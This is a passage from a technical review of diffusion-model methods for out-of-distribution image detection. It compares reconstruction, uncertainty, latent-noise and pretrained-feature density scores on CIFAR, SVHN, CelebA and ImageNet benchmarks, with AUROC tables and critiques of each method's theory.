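The upper layers of a hierarchical VAE are small and their contents are learned, whereas every layer of a diffusion model has as many values as the image and loses information only through added noise. Noise removes low-contrast, fine-scale detail regardless of its meaning. The colour of a lawn survives far more noise than the shape of an ear, even if the ear distinguishes a familiar animal from an unfamiliar one. A layer with a high noise level therefore keeps the coarse structure of the picture but may lack the details needed to identify its content.

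The fixed inference process prevents posterior collapse during training, because the noising rule sets how much information each layer holds. Inference also uses no trained encoder, so inadequate training can't make it worse on foreign images, and likelihood regret would have no encoder to optimise. The bound can still be looser for foreign images, because the denoising network has learned only from normal ones.

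A literal L^(>k) bound would also be of little use here. The last step of generation, p(x|z1), describes an image with almost no noise left, so the original has a high likelihood only if the generated image matches it almost exactly. Most diffusion scores therefore use a different measure of distance between the original and the denoised image.

### Reconstruction and likelihood scores

*Denoising Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Graham, Pinaya and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to an image at several levels, denoises each version and measures how far the results are from the original. Using many levels avoids choosing a single noise level k. According to Järve and colleagues, the score combines the mean squared error with LPIPS, a perceptual distance. LPIPS compares two images by the activations of a network trained on labelled photographs, so the score already uses information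 from outside the normal data.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.817 over 12 pairs of datasets. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the method reached 0.944 on SVHN but only 0.618 on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, it ranked CIFAR-10 photographs as slightly more normal than held-out CIFAR-100 photographs (AUROC 0.462). Scoring each image took 350 network evaluations, or 3.6 seconds on an A100 graphics card.

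Goodier and Campbell (2023) still base their score on the likelihood. Their complexity-corrected likelihood ratio compares evaluations of the variational bound at different noise levels of one model, which makes it the diffusion method most similar to the LLR^(>k) score. Both scores are meant to cancel the effect of low-level complexity.

*Projection Regret*, by Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), addresses a weakness of reconstruction scores. A diffusion model can turn almost any image into a normal-looking one with a similar background, and if the background fills most of the picture, the distance between the two says little about the object. In outline, with Π(x) for the image after noising and denoising and d for the LPIPS distance, the score is

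S(x) = d( x, Π(x) ) − d( Π(x), Π(Π(x)) )

The second distance measures how much the procedure changes an image that already looks normal. Subtracting it removes changes due to the background alone.

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) collects published results for this score. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, it reached 0.993 on SVHN and 0.775 on CIFAR-100; with CIFAR-100 as normal data, 0.945 on SVHN but 0.577 on CIFAR-10. Cancelling the background helps when the anomalies come from a different kind of scene. When both datasets contain similar photographs of animals and vehicles, the model can redraw an unfamiliar object convincingly, and the score can fall close to chance.

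Published results for diffusion scores vary a lot between papers. LMD, another score from 2023, covers parts of an image with a checkerboard mask, lets the model fill them in, and measures the LPIPS distance from the original. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Bhuyan lists an AUROC of 0.992 and Javid and colleagues list 0.821. Resizing can matter even more. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) give the example of DiffPath, a score based on an image's path through the noise levels. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged, which blurs them, and 0.502 when the larger ones were shrunk.

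### Why foreign images can reconstruct well

A denoiser trained on normal images should be worse at denoising foreign ones, but only compared with a denoiser trained on those foreign images. It can still do better on them than on normal images if they are easier to denoise. Javid and colleagues prove this for an ideal denoiser. At a given noise level, the average reconstruction error on anomalies minus that on normal images is the sum of two parts:

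- the difference in how hard the two datasets are to denoise, each with its own ideal denoiser, and
- a penalty for using the wrong denoiser on the anomalies, which is never negative.

The structure is the same as in the formula for average likelihoods, where the simplicity of anomalies can outweigh their unfamiliarity.

Suppose a normal image coordinate has variance 1, an anomalous one has variance 0.1, and the noise has variance 1. The ideal denoiser for normal data halves the noisy value. Its mean squared error is 0.5 on normal data and 0.275 on the anomalies, so the reconstruction error ranks the anomalies as more normal. The ideal denoiser for the anomalies would have an error of 0.091, so using the wrong denoiser adds 0.184 to their error. This increase is smaller than 0.409, the difference between the errors of the two ideal denoisers, each on its own data. Replacing the likelihood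 with a reconstruction error therefore does not remove the bias towards smooth images.

### Reading the denoiser's uncertainty

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use a different property of the denoiser. A noisy image could have come from many clean ones, and the spread of those possibilities is the posterior covariance. An identity due to Miyasawa connects it to the ideal denoiser D:

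Cov[ x | x_t ] = σ_t² × ∇D(x_t)

Here x_t is the image x plus noise of variance σ_t², and ∇D is the Jacobian of the denoiser. If a small change to the noisy image greatly changes the denoised one, the model's uncertainty is high in that direction. EigenScore nudges the noisy image in opposite directions, compares the two outputs, and repeats this until it has found the few directions with the largest variance. It sums these variances at each noise level, standardises each sum using normal data, and adds the results across noise levels.

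The theoretical case for the score has two gaps. Shoushtari et al. derive the divergence between two distributions from the extra error of the wrong denoiser, and conclude that a single denoiser has a larger error on anomalies. This does not follow, for the reason just given. They also argue that under heavy noise all the variances approach σ_t², which makes high noise levels uninformative. But the average posterior variance can't exceed the variance of the images themselves. The argument starts from

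Cov[ x | x_t ] = σ_t² ( I + σ_t² H )

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density of x_t, and treats H as negligible because it tends to zero. However, σ_t² H tends to −I, which cancels the leading term. What remains is the covariance of the training images, the same for every input.

High noise levels are therefore uninformative, but for a different reason. In the experiments, the AUROC of each variance fell as the noise increased. This is another difference from hierarchical VAEs, where SVHN became easier to detect as more layers were drawn from the prior.

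EigenScore was the first of the diffusion scores in these comparisons to do well on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.884. Its AUROC in the reverse direction was 0.652. Its average over the 12 pairs was 0.869, compared with 0.652 for a plain squared error. That average relied on tuning some settings on a validation set. With fixed settings, it fell to 0.834, and the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CelebA fell from 0.700 to 0.448.

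DUO combines this idea with the reconstruction error. A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose normal data lie at −1 and +1 and an anomaly lies at 0. Under heavy noise, an input could have come from either normal point, so the denoiser returns a value near 0. The anomaly then has almost no reconstruction error, while the normal points have a large one. The uncertainty is still higher for the anomaly. With noise of variance 1, an observation at 0 has a posterior variance of 1, because both normal points are equally plausible, while an observation at +1 has a posterior variance of only 0.42.

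Javid and colleagues measure uncertainty inside the network instead of at its output, because later layers may cancel the response. To choose a layer without using anomalous examples, they rotate and flip normal images and take the layer whose sensitivity best separates these from the originals. This is reasonable for photographs, where an upside-down horse is unusual, but it would work poorly for microscope slides, which have no natural orientation.

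DUO averaged 0.897 over the 12 pairs, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore, and took 0.28 seconds per image rather than 9.48. The gain came mainly from easier pairs such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where DUO scored 0.986 and EigenScore 0.810. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, DUO was no better than EigenScore (0.876 and 0.880), and with the two datasets swapped it scored 0.657. The two papers share an author, so an independent comparison would be useful.

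### Structure in the latent noise

Bomatter and colleagues introduced the SITN score, which did well on altered EEG signals, and tested it on images. To compute it, they follow a flow's path from the image back to noise and check whether the result looks Gaussian. The likelihood misses patterns in the noise because it depends only on the noise's overall magnitude and on how much the path stretches space.

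SITN measures two ways an image's noise can differ from independent Gaussian values. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the distribution of the noise's 3,072 values is from a Gaussian. The second statistic is the standard deviation of the noise's power spectrum divided by the spectrum's mean. This ratio should be 1 for independent Gaussian values, and repeating patterns such as checkerboards raise it. SITN converts each statistic to a rank among normal images and uses the larger rank as the score. The table gives its AUROCs next to those of other scores from the same models.

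| Normal data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN also averaged 0.85 over 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and snow, compared with 0.59 for the likelihood. It was weakest on reduced contrast (0.60). In the same experiments, subtracting the compressed file size from the negative log-likelihood gave 0.782 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but only 0.077 on CelebA against SVHN. With different normal data, the complexity correction can therefore make a reversed ranking worse.

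The theory behind SITN applies to whole datasets. If anomalies follow a different distribution, their noise as a group can't be exactly Gaussian, but the noise of a single anomaly may still look ordinary. The two statistics also respond to the visible traces that large areas of constant background leave in the noise, even for normal CIFAR-10 images, so SITN flags some normal images as anomalies. None of the three datasets is near-OOD for another, but the 0.671 on faces suggests that SITN would have difficulty with CIFAR-100.

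### Density on pretrained features

Another way to reduce the influence of pixel detail is to model features that already leave much of it out. Two papers from 2025 describe diffusion models trained on the output of a pretrained encoder. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, as older generative models had. When they trained one on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-10 received the higher likelihood.

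The method takes four steps:

1. Run the encoder on every normal training image and keep the feature vectors, usually 512 to 2,560 numbers each.
2. Train a small diffusion model on these vectors.
3. For a new image, compute its feature vector and follow the model's deterministic path from the vector to noise.
4. Add the log-density of the noise to the accumulated stretching along the path, which gives the log-likelihood of the features.

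This takes little compute once the encoder exists. Ding et al. trained their model in about 12 minutes on one graphics card and scored 1,500 feature vectors per second.

Järve and colleagues used the features of a ResNet-18 classifier trained on the labels of the normal data. They give a theoretical reason for using density. If anomalies are spread uniformly over the space, a score that decreases with the normal density has the highest possible AUROC, because the ratio of the anomaly density to the normal density depends only on the normal density. But whether anomalies are uniform depends on the coordinates, and the result does not identify coordinates in which anomalies are uniform.

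For near-OOD anomalies, the likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.873 with CIFAR-10 as normal data, 0.762 with CIFAR-100 and 0.522 with ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. With the same encoder, a k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) score, which measures the distance from an image's features to those of similar training images, scored 0.906, 0.802 and 0.816. Even a single Gaussian reached 0.709 on ImageNet-200, so the diffusion model probably fit the features poorly, although they contained enough information to detect the anomalies.

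Ding et al. tested much stronger encoders, using all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K as normal data. The next table gives average AUROCs over four anomaly sets. The residual score measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in normal features.

| Encoder | Trained on | Labels | Diffusion density | k-NN | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet-1K | No | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
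| DINO | ImageNet-1K | No | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2 | LVD-142M | No | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| ViT | ImageNet-21K | Yes | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.927 |

The choice of score changes the AUROC by at most 0.028 for any encoder in the table, while the choice of encoder changes it by as much as 0.31. When Ding and colleagues also gave the diffusion model the classes predicted by the ViT, the average rose to 0.964, slightly above the 0.962 of the best existing classifier-based score.

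They also found that diffusion models with a better fit to DINOv2 features detected anomalies better. Li, Lu and colleagues had found the opposite with Gaussians on ResNet-50 features. A better fit may improve detection with some encoders and worsen it with others, so a builder can't rely on fit to choose a detector.

### Combining several encoders

Each encoder ignores some kinds of change, so Bhuyan combines three to try to catch more of them. The encoders are CLIP, trained on captioned images; DINOv2, trained on images alone; and a ResNet-50. Bhuyan trains two diffusion models per encoder, one on the raw features and one on standardised features, and converts each log-likelihood to a p-value using held-out normal images. The detector takes the smaller p-value for each encoder, recalibrates it, and flags the image if the smallest of the three recalibrated values is below a threshold. This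 is the same approach as testing several values of k and keeping the most extreme result.

These are AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as normal data. CIFAR-10-C consists of corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion density, CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| Diffusion density, DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| Diffusion density, ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
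| All three combined | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| k-NN, CLIP | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| k-NN, DINOv2 | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| k-NN, ResNet-50 | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 |

The combination is the only score that stays above 0.94 on all three sets. Bhuyan proves that the smallest p-value falls below a given threshold at least as often as any single p-value. This does not guarantee better detection, because the builder has to make the threshold stricter to keep the same false alarm rate, as with several values of k. On CIFAR-100, the combination did worse than DINOv2 alone.

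Bhuyan attributes the 0.569 on corrupted images to DINOv2 features being nearly the same before and after corruption. But k-NN reached 0.867 with the same encoder, so the features still contain much of the information needed to detect corruption, and the diffusion model failed to use it. k-NN also did much better than the density on SVHN, with both DINOv2 and ResNet-50 features. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, the density on DINOv2 features detected SVHN poorly (0.642) but CIFAR-10 well (0.923). This may be a mild form of the old problem, with simple images such as SVHN's house numbers crowded into a dense region of feature space.

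### The near-OOD gap

The next table compares the main scores on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100, with each as normal data in turn, and on SVHN with CIFAR-100 as normal data. The second column lists what each score uses besides unlabelled normal images.

| Score | Outside information | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, Graham and colleagues | LPIPS network | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.870 |
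| Projection Regret | LPIPS network | 0.775 | 0.577 | 0.945 |
| EigenScore | None | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.661 |
| DUO | None | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.839 |
| Combined encoders | Three encoders | 0.942 | 0.892 | 0.806 |
| k-NN, DINOv2 | DINOv2 encoder | 0.976 | 0.930 | 0.881 |

With the same normal data, Projection Regret is the best of these methods on SVHN but close to chance on CIFAR-10. Someone who tested only on SVHN would choose it over the DINOv2 detector, which is far better at recognising unfamiliar objects. The pixel-space method that adds a threshold on intrinsic dimension beat the other pixel-space scores on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, with 0.791, but reached only 0.560 when the two datasets were swapped.

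The AUROCs in the two directions would sum to 1 if the training data made no difference. They sum to 1.08 for the reconstruction score, 1.53 for DUO and 1.91 for k-NN on DINOv2.

Even the best detector here would produce many false alarms if anomalies are rare. For k-NN on DINOv2 with CIFAR-10 as normal data, Bhuyan reports a false positive rate of 11.0% at 95% true positives. If one image in 1,000 is an anomaly, the detector would raise more than 50 false alarms for every anomaly it catches, whether anomalies or normal images count as the positive class.

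### What the encoder contributes

A hierarchical VAE for CIFAR-10 learns from 50,000 images. DINOv2 learned from 142 million, about 2,800 times as many, and they almost certainly include most of the kinds of object in CIFAR-100. Its features therefore already distinguish a tractor from a truck, and a detector built on them only has to learn which feature values are normal. This is easier than the original problem, where the builder has only normal examples.

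The encoder accounts for a large part of the gain. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the same density method reached 0.770 with ResNet-50 and 0.964 with DINOv2. Replacing the density with k-NN added only 0.012. EigenScore and DUO reached about 0.88 with no outside data. DINOv2's advantage over them is about 0.10 in this direction and about 0.27 in the reverse direction.

Training an encoder with labels does not seem to improve detection consistently. In the ImageNet experiments, the label-trained ViT beat DINOv2 by 0.020 with a diffusion density as the anomaly score, but trailed it by 0.006 with k-NN. Five other label-trained encoders reached 0.817 to 0.916 with the diffusion density, all below DINOv2. Ding and colleagues list ImageNet-21K, a collection with about 21,000 categories, as the training data for all six label-trained encoders. This is doubtful for at least one, DeiT, whose developers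 designed it to train on ImageNet-1K alone.

The larger collection could also give an unfair advantage. One of the four anomaly sets, ImageNet-O, consists of images from ImageNet categories outside the 1,000 normal ones. An encoder trained on ImageNet-21K has probably learned from labelled examples of those categories, even though the test treats them as anomalies.

MAE and DINO are the fairest comparison with a hierarchical VAE because both were trained without labels on the dataset that served as normal data. The two also have the same architecture. MAE, which learns to fill in the pixels of hidden patches, had an average AUROC of 0.638. DINO, which learns to give similar features to different crops and colourings of the same picture, reached 0.872. An encoder can therefore support good detection without outside images or labels, as long as its training objective does not reward pixel detail.

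DINO's training still differs from the CIFAR-10 experiments. It uses about 1.3 million ImageNet-1K images, and its crops and colour changes reflect a human judgement about which differences don't matter. If a change of colour were the anomaly, as it might be on a production line, this training would make it harder to detect. A direct test would be to train a model with DINO's objective from scratch on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then compare k-NN on its features with the likelihood ratio from a hierarchical VAE.

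On medical images, the diffusion density detected anomalies less well when the encoder's training data did not fit the task. Ding et al. treated healthy tissue as normal and tumours as anomalies. The density scored 0.894 and 0.815 with two encoders trained on microscope slides, but only 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. One of the two slide collections includes The Cancer Genome Atlas, so that encoder's training data already contained images of tumours.
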